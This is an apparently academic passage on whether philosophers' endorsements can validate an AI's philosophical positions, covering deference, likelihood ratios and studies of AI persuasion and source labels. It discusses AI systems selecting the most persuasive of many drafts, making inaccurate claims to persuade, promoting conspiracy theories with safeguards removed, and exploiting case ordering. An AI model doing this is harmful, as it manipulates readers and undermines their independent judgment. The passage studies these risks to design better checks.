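| 99% | 99.6% | 97% |

In the last two rows, the philosopher should think the position is probably true even when it fails the check. They will honestly say they believe it whether it passes or fails, so their answer adds no evidence, even though they checked every step and never treated the AI as infallible. With a check this accurate, this happens whenever more than about 78% of the AI's positions are true.

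The reliability dilemma is that endorsement by philosophers would work worst for the AI systems whose positions people would most like to validate. If an AI is unreliable, philosophers have little reason to defer to it, and their agreement can add much support for its position. As it becomes more reliable, they have more reason to defer, and their agreement adds less.

Asking the philosopher for a probability helps, because a yes would not distinguish 96% from 72%. But a reader could then count the AI's record twice. Suppose 90% of the AI's positions are true, so the reader starts with odds of 9 to 1. The philosopher reports 96%, or odds of 24 to 1. If the reader treats this as new evidence and multiplies the two, the odds become 216 to 1, a probability above 99%. But the philosopher's odds already include the AI's record. The check itself multiplied the odds by only 24/9, or about 2.67,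 so the correct probability is still 96%.

The mistake is worse if the philosopher didn't check anything and reported 90% by repeating the AI's record. A reader who multiplied the odds would turn 9 to 1 into 81 to 1 and be almost 99% confident because two parties seemed to agree, when only the AI had examined the question. To correct for this, readers need to know how much weight the philosopher gave to the AI's record, which the philosopher may not know.

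### When four philosophers in five defer

A real panel will probably include some people who check and some who defer. Suppose each member has an 80% chance of accepting the AI's position without checking it, whether it is true or false, and otherwise relies on the check described above. A member then endorses a true position 96% of the time, because they defer in 80% of cases and the check passes a true position in 80% of the rest. They endorse a false position 86% of the time.

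| A panel member's verdict | If the position is true | If it is false | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorses, when everyone checks | 80% | 30% | 2.67 to 1 in favour |
| Endorses, when four in five defer | 96% | 86% | 1.12 to 1 in favour |
| Rejects, when everyone checks | 20% | 70% | 3.5 to 1 against |
| Rejects, when four in five defer | 4% | 14% | 3.5 to 1 against |

If 30% of the AI's positions are true, an endorsement from someone who checked a position raises the probability that it is true to 53%. An endorsement from a member of the mostly deferring panel raises it only to 32%. A rejection lowers it to 11% in both cases, because deferring philosophers never reject anything and so every rejection comes from someone who checked.

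Suppose 20 such philosophers make judgments that are independent given whether the position is true. A unanimous endorsement then has a likelihood ratio of about 9, only a little more than endorsements from two philosophers who are known to have checked. The ratio falls to 2.3 for a vote of 19 to 1 and to about 0.6 for a vote of 18 to 2, which makes the 18 to 2 vote evidence against the position even though 90% of the panel endorsed it.

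Rejections keep their weight as evidence only if they come from checking. If half of the philosophers who don't defer reject anything written by an AI, each rejection counts only 1.4 to 1 against the position. Even without such prejudice, deference makes useful rejections rarer. When most of the panel defers, a member rejects 14% of false positions on average, compared with 70% if everyone checked. If Lange is right that users will assume the AI has already considered their objections, some philosophers who do check may not report the problems they find.

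### Judging as if the AI had not spoken

Perhaps philosophers can believe what the AI's record supports but report something else in their assessments. Barnett's *Philosophy Without Belief* proposes a form of reasoning that might allow this, although its subject is disagreement among philosophers rather than AI. He compares this reasoning to that of a juror who has seen a video of the crime, which police collected without a warrant. The judge can tell the juror to set the video aside and decide what the remaining evidence supports, even if the juror can't help believing that the defendant is guilty.

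Another of Barnett's examples shows what asking only for beliefs would miss. Basil and Sage each work on a hard logic problem after taking a drug that makes them wrong about half the time. Basil reasons correctly, while Sage loses track of a negation sign and reaches the opposite answer. Because both know about the drug, both end up 50% confident in each answer. Their beliefs match, but if asked to set the drug aside, they would give different answers, and Basil's would be right.

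Such verdicts can also make a group more accurate. In Barnett's logic team, one member is right 90% of the time and the other four are right 75% of the time. If the four all defer to the best member, the team is right 90% of the time. If everyone votes for their own answer and those answers are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. So a member can sensibly vote for an answer they think is probably wrong.

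This advantage disappears if the best member is far better than the rest. *Six Roles for Inclination*, which develops the same example, concedes that someone who is right 60% of the time should defer to a teammate who is right 99% of the time. If that teammate and four members at 60% decided by majority vote, the team would be right only 82% of the time. When the AI is the best member, validation can use the others' independent judgments as evidence of how far to trust its answer, without letting them overrule it. Four agreements reduce the AI's chance of being wrong from 1% to about 0.2%, and four disagreements raise it to about 5%. It would take twelve of these weaker reasoners, all disagreeing, to make the AI's answer more likely wrong than right.

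It is better to ask philosophers what the arguments themselves seem to them to support now than what they would have concluded had they never seen the AI's verdict. *Six Roles for Inclination* describes a team member who gets too anxious to solve anything when alone, so her honest answer to the second question would be "nothing".

People may not be able to answer that question reliably. Barnett notes that in an optical illusion, two patches of the same shade still look different after the viewer learns that they match. Impressions can therefore survive contrary information, and a philosopher might still see a flaw in an argument that a trusted AI has endorsed. But if the philosopher had known the AI's verdict from the start, that impression might never have formed. They might have searched less hard for flaws, and then sincerely reported that the argument seemed sound. Organisers would do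 better to keep the AI's verdict from assessors than to ask them to ignore it, but assessors can usually tell from an argument what its author concluded.

### Rating the AI without using the disputed reasoning

Elga recommends setting aside one's own reasoning about the disputed question. Suppose two equally good judges of horse races often disagree about which horse won. If one of them always gave their own judgment a 70% chance of being right, after many disagreements that judge would become very confident of being the better one, without learning the result of a single race. Elga thinks this is absurd. In his view, people who disagree with an advisor should use the probability they would have given to being right before they thought the question through, adjusted for what they have learned about the circumstances.

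Elga's advice would stop philosophers from downgrading an AI merely because it disagreed with them. But their resulting beliefs would give the AI's verdict as much weight as its reliability deserves. Validation requires philosophers to rely on their own reasoning and leave out the AI's verdict, so they would still face the reliability dilemma even if they followed the advice perfectly.

Elga also explains why his method often gives no neutral rating of someone's reliability in ethics and politics. For a multiplication problem, one can judge a friend's ability from their training and past results. But suppose Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and have already argued about whether humans have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some terminally ill infants, and how much rights matter. Even if Ann sets aside her reasoning about abortion, she thinks Beth is wrong about most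 of these related questions, so she doesn't think Beth is as likely as she is to be right about abortion.

Philosophers who defer to an AI because of its record may have judged that record by whether its answers matched their own. A utilitarian who has seen it defend utilitarian answers to other questions will think it reliable and defer to its next answer, while a Kantian will not. The number who endorse the new position will then partly measure how many philosophers already shared the AI's general outlook.

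### Why experts should form their own views

*The Epistemic Value of Expert Autonomy* (Dellsén, 2020) argues that experts' independence mainly benefits other people, which is a reason to ask philosophers not to defer even if deferring would often make them individually more accurate. A doctor who gives a second opinion may believe the first doctor's diagnosis, but the patient wants the second doctor's own reading of the symptoms and test results. Dellsén distinguishes belief from "expert acceptance", which means treating something as true when speaking as an expert. Experts can let their colleagues' opinions influence what they believe but not what they accept.

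Experts who judge for themselves may individually be no more accurate than if they had trusted their colleagues, and their field may reach agreement more slowly. Dellsén still thinks this autonomy has some value, because agreement among autonomous experts is a better guide for people who must rely on them, including policymakers and experts in other fields, such as astrophysicists who use results from particle physics. Dellsén later restricted the claim to people whom others might consult on the question. A philosopher could therefore defer to an AI about how to live, but set its verdict aside when serving on a panel.

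Dellsén supports this with a proof about two groups of experts. Dellsén assumes that each expert in one group is as likely to accept a hypothesis as their counterpart in the other, and that the groups are equally likely to agree on it if it is true. Agreement in the group whose members depend less on one another then makes the hypothesis more probable than agreement in the other group does.

The argument depends largely on the requirement that the groups agree equally often on true hypotheses. Suppose a hypothesis has an even chance of being true, and two experts each accept 80% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones.

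| How the second expert judges | Both accept if true | Both accept if false | Probability when both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 64% | 9% | 88% |
| Copies only when the hypothesis is false | 64% | 30% | 68% |
| Copies every time | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| Copies only when the hypothesis is true | 80% | 9% | 90% |

The first two rows meet Dellsén's conditions, and independence is clearly better. In the last row, the experts depend on each other, but their agreement is slightly more reliable than if they had judged independently. Dellsén allows for some cases in which the more dependent group agrees more often on truths, provided that its extra dependence is large enough by comparison. The last row does not meet that condition. Nobody can copy only true hypotheses, but someone who is good at telling when a colleague is right comes closer. Dellsén's argument is therefore strongest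 against blind followers, such as a philosopher who accepts an AI's positions because of its general record.

### Deferring on moral questions

Some philosophers think moral questions are a special case, because there is something wrong with deferring on them even to a reliable source. In 2009, Alison Hills discussed a woman who takes a trustworthy friend's word that eating meat is wrong. Hills allows that the woman might know it is wrong, but thinks she lacks moral understanding, which includes being able to explain why it is wrong and to work out what follows in similar cases. The same year, Sarah McGrath asked why purely moral deference seems so odd if there are moral facts, given that people defer on other factual matters all the time.

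Lackey discusses a more practical difficulty that McGrath had raised in 2008. We can usually identify experts best when we have an uncontroversial way to check who gets things right, and we have none for morality. An AI might build a good record on what Lackey, following Alvin Goldman, calls secondary questions, such as which arguments exist and how leading researchers have responded to them. People who disagree about abortion can often agree about which considerations are relevant. But a good record on these questions doesn't show that the AI is right about abortion itself.

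Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference. As Lackey reports, Sliwa points out that someone who suspects their moral judgment is biased can't count on further reflection to correct it, since the reflection may be biased too. Lackey gives the example of a person who knows they are bad at recognising sexism and has a colleague who is excellent at it. This person will probably do worse by weighing the colleague's opinion against their own unreliable impressions than by simply accepting it.

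Sliwa's argument seems right for someone who needs to know how to act, and it is compatible with Hills's point, since a person can accept advice now and try to understand it later. But neither makes deference a second check. Hills's account suggests a way to identify some of the philosophers who defer. Organisers could ask endorsers to explain why the AI's position is right and to apply it to a case the AI didn't discuss. People who had only deferred would often struggle, though a careful reader might repeat the AI's explanation without having tested it.

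### Endorsing a view without believing it

Even if philosophers don't defer, their endorsement may not express a belief. Barnett assumes, for the sake of argument, that widespread disagreement in philosophy often makes it irrational to believe a controversial view. Philosophers still want to defend views that seem right to them. Barnett suggests that their views should be the ones the arguments seem to them to support, leaving aside whether other philosophers agree.

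In Barnett's example, Pat finds the arguments for physicalism convincing, as do most specialists at the time. The majority then turns to dualism, but the new arguments don't impress Pat. She might now think dualism is more likely, and would be wise to bet on it, yet Barnett thinks she can sincerely remain a physicalist. Sanford Goldberg proposes instead that philosophers speculate, which requires thinking that a view is more likely than not while recognising that the evidence doesn't justify believing it. On that account, Pat could no longer hold her view. Barnett also doubts that the account suits debates with three equally popular theories, where a philosopher who respects everyone's judgment should give each only about a one-in-three chance.

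An endorsement provides different evidence under each of these accounts. If Pat endorses an AI's position in Barnett's sense, and sets aside both the AI's verdict and her colleagues', she is reporting her own assessment, which is better for validation than a report of what she believes. If she endorses it in Goldberg's sense, she may be relying on the AI's record or the majority's opinion.

Or she may endorse the position because somebody ought to develop it. Will Fleisher argues that researchers can rationally endorse a theory, and so commit to defending it, without believing it, partly because inquiry goes better when people pursue different theories. Barnett gives a medical example of this division of labour. Forty-five of fifty doctors think that drug X works better, and five, including Holly, favour drug Y. In past disputes the larger group has been right nine times out of ten. Holly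 should give her patients X, but it may make sense for her to study Y. If an AI proposed Y and Holly published three papers on it, anyone counting papers would count her as a supporter, although she wouldn't prescribe it.

A survey can separate some of these attitudes by asking both whether the argument seems sound, setting aside the AI's verdict, and how likely the position is to be true, all things considered. A philosopher who finds the argument unsound but gives the position an 80% chance of being true would say yes if asked only whether they agreed with the AI. They may be deferring to the AI, or they may have other reasons for accepting the conclusion.

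## Being persuaded without having checked

An AI's writing can persuade a philosopher who has resolved not to defer to the AI. Hiding the author's identity does nothing to prevent this, because the philosopher trusts the argument rather than the author.

Premise 3, that philosophers' assessments respond to merit, can fail because of presentation alone. Fluent prose can make a weak step seem obvious. An AI can draft many versions of an argument and show only the most convincing one, or offer so many considerations that nobody checks them all. In each case, the philosopher still weighs the reasons personally and sincerely endorses the position.

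### Advice with and without reasons

If people follow advice because of the reasons it gives, advice with reasons should influence them more than advice without. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT’s advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, tested this online in May 2023. Lay participants judged whether it was right to push a stranger off a bridge into the path of a runaway trolley to stop it from killing five people. They first read advice for or against pushing him, either as a bare recommendation or with several sentences of argument added. The researchers attributed the advice to either ChatGPT or a moral advisor. They analysed the answers of 1,269 people who could afterwards correctly identify both the advisor and the advice.

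| Source and form of the advice | Thought pushing was right, if advised to push | Thought pushing was right, if advised not to |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, without argument | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, without argument | 78% | 19% |

The direction of the advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points. Adding an argument made no statistically significant difference, whoever the advisor was. Participants found ChatGPT's advice more plausible when it came with an argument (3.95 versus 3.29 on a 0-to-6 scale), but they did not follow it more often.

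People who followed ChatGPT's reasoned advice also rated that advice more plausible than people who followed the same advice from the moral advisor (4.31 against 3.79). Krügel and colleagues suspect that people took the advice to escape a hard choice and justified it afterwards. On this account, they credited the reasoning because they didn't see ChatGPT as much of a moral authority. If that is right, asking people who endorse an argument how good they found it won't show whether it convinced them.

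Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also studied laypeople, using everyday dilemmas. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds it would sell for $300 online. In their first study, 189 people read four-sentence passages of advice, all written by GPT-4o. The advice influenced them equally whether the researchers attributed it to the AI or to a human with a philosophy doctorate.

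In the next study, 490 people judged a dilemma and then tried out an advice system. It gave half of them useful answers and the other half nonsense, such as recommending daily interpretive dance to someone whose teammates weren't doing their share. Everyone then read sensible advice about the original dilemma, supposedly from the same system. People who had seen the nonsense trusted the system less, but the advice changed their judgments as much as it changed the other group's.

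Even if people ignore who wrote the advice, they may not weigh its argument closely. In a further study, 663 people read advice to take the selfish option, supported by good reasons, no reasons or absurd ones (laptops might become sentient and feel underappreciated). They gave their judgments on a scale from −50 for the selfish option to 50 for the altruistic one. Taken together, the people who read good reasons or none moved from 25.3 to 16.9, and good reasons had no statistically significant advantage over no reasons. Absurd reasons moved people about 7 points toward the altruistic option, which the researchers had not predicted in their pre-registration. Landes and colleagues conclude that people check only whether advice "seems good enough" and then defer to it.

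Good reasons may still have helped a little. The group that read no reasons moved 6.9 points, so the group that read good ones must have moved about 10, and a study of this size could easily miss a difference of 3 points. Philosophers assessing an article would also have longer arguments to examine and much more time to do it. But if they screened out only absurd arguments, their endorsement would have a likelihood ratio close to 1, because a competent AI can avoid absurdity whichever side it argues.

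### Volume and selection

The largest experiments on AI persuasion are about politics, and their participants are also laypeople. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025; later published in *Science*), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them on one of 707 issues. Of eight strategies, supplying facts and evidence was the most effective. It moved opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 when the model was told only to be as persuasive as it could. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points.

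Accuracy tended to fall as persuasiveness rose. Claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate 62% of the time when it was told to use information, and 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conditions, models made about 22 checkable claims per conversation and 30% of them were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims probably weren't what made the models more persuasive, because when the researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive.

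In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several groups of people, including 56 elite debaters. The AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters. It wrote 294 words per reply, compared with their 54, and when the researchers held it to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching. Listeners were poor at noticing errors. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with listeners' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. The experts in these experiments were doing the persuading, so the results don't show how well experts resist persuasion.

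Philosophers can't look up most philosophical premises, but an argument with many premises could still be hard to check. Suppose an argument makes 22 claims, one of which is both false and essential. A philosopher who examines three at random has a 14% chance of examining the false one. A good philosopher would instead examine the claims that look weak, but might still miss the false one if a persuasive writer has made it look strong.

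Selecting replies for persuasiveness could do more damage. In some of the 2025 experiments, a second model scored at least 12 possible replies at each turn for predicted persuasiveness and chose the highest-scoring one. For open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and lowered accuracy by 2.2 points. The gain in persuasion was smaller for commercial models.

Suppose a philosopher's check passes 80% of arguments for true positions and 30% of arguments for false ones, so a pass favours truth by a likelihood ratio of about 2.67. Now suppose an AI drafts 12 arguments for each position, each with an independent chance of passing, and submits one it can predict will pass. It will find such an argument for a false position 98.6% of the time, and almost always for a true one. The ratio then falls to about 1.01, although the philosopher checks as carefully as before. In practice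 the drafts would share flaws and the AI would sometimes predict wrongly, so the ratio would fall less. Organisers should still ask how many drafts the developer discarded and how it chose between them.

Strong persuasion by AI may depend on having people's attention. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) found that one open conversation with an AI moved opinions by about half a point on a five-point scale, ten times the effect of eight weeks of covert persuasion. The situation of a philosopher who has agreed to assess an AI's argument is much closer to that of people in the open conversation.

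### Whether philosophical training protects

There are reasons to expect philosophers to do better than laypeople. Deanna Kuhn found in 1991 that philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. But the order in which philosophers read about cases changes their judgments, even though it has nothing to do with merit.

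In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman presented hypothetical moral cases in different orders to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Order affected all the groups to a similar degree. In *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they looked for conditions in which expertise would help. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Some participants rated how bad it was to divert a runaway boxcar so that it killed one person instead of five, and how bad it was to save the five by pushing somebody in front of it. Of these participants, 24% rated the two actions as equally bad when the switch case came first, compared with 45% when the push case came first.

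Philosophers were not significantly less affected than the other academics, although one analysis showed a slight trend that way. Half of the participants were told to consider arguments on both sides and different versions of the case, and had to wait at least 15 seconds before answering. They took about twice as long as the others but showed the same order effects. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these cases, or stable opinions about them, were no less affected. Among professors specialising in ethics, the share who rated the two cases equally bad rose from 26% to 56% when the switch case came second. Among the other philosophers it rose from 42% to 52%, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant.

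Wording also affected philosophers' answers. When a choice between two responses to a disaster was described in terms of deaths, 79% of philosophers preferred the riskier response, compared with 32% when it was described in terms of lives saved. David Mandel has objected that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which could make both preferences rational. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that the wording should then have had the same effect on the second scenario people read, but those answers were closer to an even split.

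The results of a later pre-registered study are slightly more favourable to philosophers. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five kinds of framing on moral philosophers and laypeople. Framing affected both groups overall. The effect looked smaller for philosophers, but the difference was not significant. In one scenario, a man can divert a shark from five swimmers towards a fisherman. Whether the result was described as saving the five or killing the fisherman significantly affected only the laypeople's judgments, and even that effect would not be significant after correcting for testing several scenarios. Philosophers may resist some framings, but Horvath and Wiegmann point out that nobody can tell which ones without testing them.

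Philosophers' general principles may be steadier than their judgments of cases. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases changed how many philosophers accepted that harming someone as a means is worse than harming them as a side effect (62% against 46%). In the 2015 study, the difference was smaller (62% against 59%) and could easily be due to chance. The cases still had some influence. Philosophers who had read about the push were less likely than those who had read about the trapdoor to say that harming someone face to face is morally better than doing it impersonally (22% against 32%).

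Rating a short story in a minute or so differs from assessing an article, which one can reread and argue with. But many philosophical arguments rely on judgments about cases, and the author chooses the order of the cases. An AI arguing that pushing is no worse than switching would have reason to present the push first. This is a simple form of Carlsmith's worry that an AI might be able to predict which presentation will produce which answer.

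### Arguing both sides

Organisers can measure persuasion without knowing the correct answer. In a two-sided test, they randomly divide philosophers into two groups. The AI argues for a claim to one group and against it to the other. Exactly one side is right, so one group hears a case for a false position. If 60% of each group adopt the side they hear, the philosophers are as likely to adopt the false side as the true one. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so their agreement is no evidence for either side.

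The readers may have been reasonable, since someone who hears a good case for one side of a finely balanced question should probably lean that way. But anyone who knew which side the AI was arguing could have predicted the result without knowing whether the claim was true.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, ran a version of this test with 3,996 American laypeople. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. Automated fact-checking rated 91% of the theories false, so here the researchers mostly knew which side was right. In a study using a model with its safeguards removed, arguing for a theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1, but the difference between the sizes of these effects was not statistically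 significant. Participants rated the arguments for the theories as slightly stronger than those against them.

Large changes of mind were more often towards the truth. Sixteen per cent of those who heard the case against a theory moved at least 40 points in that direction, compared with 7% who moved as far the other way. If only a move of that size counts as uptake, the likelihood ratio is about 2.3 (16/7). The researchers made this comparison after seeing the data, but it is a good reason to record how far philosophers move as well as which side they end up on.

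People were also more careful in public. When the AI argued as instructed, its arguments against a conspiracy theory changed what people were willing to post about it roughly three times as much as its arguments for it did. Philosophers may likewise be more careful about what they endorse in print, though being wrong about personal identity is less embarrassing than posting about a conspiracy theory.

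Telling the model to use only accurate claims reduced the effect of arguing for conspiracy theories to 4.6 points and left the effect of arguing against them at 11. Part of the reduction came from conversations in which the model wouldn't argue for the theory. When it did argue, it could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context. A philosophical argument with only true premises can mislead in the same way if it omits a consideration that would defeat the conclusion.

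When an AI argues both sides of a question and one side wins more philosophers, that side may still be wrong, because more of them may have favoured it beforehand. Suppose 79% accept a claim after hearing the case for it, but only 51% reject it after hearing the case against. Perhaps 70% already leaned towards the claim, and the AI kept everyone who already agreed with the side it argued and converted 30% of the rest. That would give 70 + 9 = 79% for the claim and 30 + 21 = 51% against it, so the whole difference would come from the philosophers' earlier opinions. Organisers can correct for this by recording opinions before the arguments are heard and comparing only the conversion rates, which are both 30% here.

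But conversion rates can differ for reasons unrelated to truth. Landes and colleagues found that selfish advice moved people 22.2 points on average and altruistic advice 14.8, perhaps because people who start out fairly altruistic have less room to become more so. *What Should (A)I Do?* (Wolff, 2026) found that in dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others, advice based on moral rules changed people's choices, while advice to do the most good overall had little effect. These results don't show that selfishness and rule-based ethics are correct. The AI may also argue better for one side. In the experiments by Costello and colleagues, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the conspiracy theory even when told to argue for it.

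Suppose organisers could rule out all of these explanations and still found conversion rates of 50% for the claim and 20% against it. Readers would be 2.5 times as likely to adopt the true position as the false one if the claim is true, but 2.5 times as likely to adopt the false one if it is false. To find out which, organisers would need results from questions whose answers they already know. On a single open question, the two-sided test can show that uptake is worthless as evidence, but not that it is good evidence.

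### Waiting and hearing objections

Organisers can also ask philosophers again later. In the 2025 political experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, after five to ten months, the effect of talking to an AI fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of talking to a person fell from 7.3 to 0.4. A panel that votes straight after reading may therefore record many endorsements that would not last.

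If an argument's effect fades, that doesn't show the argument was bad, because people forget good arguments too. A lasting effect doesn't show that people checked the argument properly, either. Hackenburg and colleagues note that persuasion without much critical thought usually fades faster, so they might have expected the AI's influence to fade faster than people's, but it did not. It would help to ask philosophers at the second survey to reconstruct the argument and name its weakest premise. This would identify those who still accept the conclusion but can't remember why, and so are relying on an old impression.

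Hearing the best objections is probably a better test. After the AI had argued for a conspiracy theory, Costello and colleagues told participants that it had misled them and had another instance of the model correct its false claims. In the first study, belief then fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its level before the experiment. In a later study, participants who had heard the case against a theory also received corrections, but the effect of that case persisted. The corrections thus reversed the persuasion only when the AI had argued for the false side, whereas the original conversations had mostly failed to favor the true side.

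On open philosophical questions, nobody can supply corrections, only objections, and a capable AI can produce impressive objections to a true position. So both groups in a two-sided test should hear objections from an equally capable system, and organisers should vary which side has the last word. If philosophers adopt whatever they heard last, their endorsement is again no evidence of which side is right. Wolff gives some reason for hope. When an AI and a human gave participants conflicting advice, participants based their decisions on the advice's content and how helpful they found it, rather than on who gave it, though helpful advice may still be wrong.

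### Whether persuasion is just what assessment is

A defender of validation can reply that this demands a kind of check philosophy doesn't have. A chemist who doubts a result can repeat the experiment, but a philosopher can only consider the premises, see whether the conclusion follows, and be persuaded by the reasons or not. On this view, a philosopher who is persuaded by a good argument has already assessed it.

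The reply is partly right. Every check ends with something seeming true, and the order effects show that even experts' impressions of cases are not entirely stable. But before relying on such an impression, philosophers can restate the argument in plainer words, test its principle on cases the AI didn't mention, or work out what else its premises would commit them to. Each of these is another chance to find the flaw in a bad argument, so an endorsement after such checks should have a higher likelihood ratio than one after reading alone.

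A philosopher can run a rough two-sided test alone by trying to write an equally good argument for the opposite conclusion. If they succeed, finding the AI's argument convincing was little reason to accept its conclusion. Failure is some evidence for the AI's position, but the philosopher may have failed only because the AI is better at writing arguments.

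## How an AI label changes ratings of arguments and advice

An assessor who isn't swayed by good prose may still judge an argument differently after learning that a machine wrote it. Premise 3 then fails in another way, because the assessment responds to the source. The label effect is the change in the rating of the same text when readers are told who or what wrote it. If an AI's essay gets a lower mark than a professor's, the cause may be this effect or a difference in quality.

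### Crossing the true source with the stated source

Experimenters can separate the two with a two-by-two design. They collect texts by AIs and by humans, then tell some readers of each text that a human wrote it and others that an AI did, whatever the truth. Suppose readers gave these invented marks out of ten:

| True source | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 6.0 | 5.2 |
| AI | 7.0 | 6.2 |

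The AI's essays score one point higher than the human ones under either label, and the AI label lowers any essay's score by 0.8 points. These effects nearly cancel when every essay is labeled honestly. An experimenter who used only honest labels would therefore see 6.2 for the AI's essays and 6.0 for the human ones, and conclude that they were about equally good.

The label's effect can differ between AI and human essays. If the AI label lowered ratings by 0.8 points for AI essays but only 0.2 for human essays, there would be no single label effect to correct for. The design also measures only the difference between ratings under the two labels. To find out whether "AI" lowers ratings or "human" raises them, experimenters need a third group of readers who see no label.

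*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) applied the full design, including the third group, to advice to a friend facing a break-up. It used the 50 texts by people and 50 by OpenAI's GPT-4 that earlier readers had thought most human. In the first experiment, 641 people rated from 1 to 5 how satisfied they would be with the advice.

| True source | Labelled human | No label | Labelled AI |
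|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.64 | 3.60 | 3.52 |
| GPT-4 | 4.13 | 4.08 | 3.91 |

GPT-4's advice scored 0.44 points higher than the human advice on average (d = 0.41, the difference in standard deviations). The AI label lowered scores by about 0.17 points compared with the human label, a difference that missed the researchers' strict threshold for statistical significance. The researchers had dropped 288 people who couldn't recall what the instructions said about authorship, leaving 268 in the AI-label group and only 155 in the group without a label. Dropping people based on what they recalled after seeing the label can make the groups differ in other ways, so the small differences in the table deserve some caution.

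The design keeps the label the same, but AI and human texts still differ in both content and style. Readers may have given GPT-4 higher scores because they liked its prose, so the scores don't show that it reasoned better.

### Blind comparisons of moral writing

The best-known studies of AI moral writing compare unlabeled texts. They measure how much readers like an AI's work when they don't know its source, but they don't test how a label changes ratings.

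*Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues, 2024) adapted a proposal by Allen and colleagues for a comparative moral version of the Turing test. A machine passes this version if judges rate its moral answers at least as highly as a person's, even if they can tell the two apart. The final sample of 286 American adults compared ten pairs of short passages on why an act, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral or robbing someone at gunpoint, is or isn't wrong. GPT-4 wrote one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course wrote the other. The researchers didn't mention AI at this stage, and only seven participants guessed that it was involved.

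Readers thought GPT-4's passages more intelligent, fair, rational and trustworthy than the student's, and agreed with them more. The effect size for overall quality was large (r = 0.64), but r here reflects how consistently readers leaned towards GPT-4 rather than how strongly. The typical reader preferred GPT-4's passage in only 1.4 more pairs out of ten than the student's.

The students were not experts, though the researchers had picked the best answers from a class of 68. When Aharoni and colleagues then revealed that a computer had written one passage in each pair, 80% of readers identified it more than half the time. The researchers suggest that readers may have recognized it by its higher quality. A published reply, *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, attributes the preference for the computer's passages to style.

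In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, a philosopher who writes the New York Times advice column "The Ethicist". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas without knowing that an AI had written some of it. They rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct, but no more nuanced. GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns.

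*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2026) avoided this problem by using 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release. The researchers also gave GPT-4 one of Appiah's replies to imitate, to make the styles more alike. Unusually, the 187 participants in their pilot study included people who think about ethics for a living. Of the 13 academics, four pastors and one rabbi they recruited, 17 responded.

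Six of these experts rated single pieces of advice, and the other eleven chose the more useful of two. The eleven picked GPT-4's advice 55.5% of the time, compared with 59.6% for participants recruited online. With so few experts, the result is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 75%, so it can't show that the experts found the two kinds of advice equally good. Advice can also be useful without being correct. A pastor, for example, might find advice useful because it would comfort the person asking.

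Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, that Appiah attributed the result to the AI's persuasiveness and its ability to find a "cultural average". If he is right, blind readers preferred the advice partly because it was close to what most people already think, and popularity is a poor guide to whether a contested moral view is true.

### How disclosure changed the "Ethicist" results

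In their main study, Meincke and colleagues measured an effect of disclosing the source of advice. They randomly divided 642 laypeople into three groups. The first group read only the dilemmas and wanted advice from an AI rather than a human expert in 27.4% of cases. The second read both pieces of advice with their true sources and found the AI's more useful in 46.8% of cases. The third read the same advice without the sources and found the AI's more useful in 53.7%.

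The jump from 27.4% to 46.8% may be partly due to a change in the question, since the first group said whose advice they would prefer and the second said which advice was more useful. The second and third groups answered the same question about the same texts, so disclosure lowered the AI's figure by about seven percentage points.

Meincke and colleagues describe this as aversion to algorithms, but readers also rated each piece of advice from 1 to 7, and those ratings suggest something else. Their regression implies these averages:

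| Advice from | Source shown | Source hidden |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4.90 | 5.05 |
| Appiah | 5.18 | 4.94 |

Showing the source lowered GPT-4's rating by 0.15 points, which was not statistically significant, and raised Appiah's by 0.24. So about three-fifths of the change in the gap came from the higher ratings for Appiah. As a famous newspaper's ethicist, he may benefit from a prestige effect that an unknown human author would not. A panel that reads only an AI's argument has no labelled human text to favour, so the seven-point loss may overstate how much an AI label would lower the panel's ratings.

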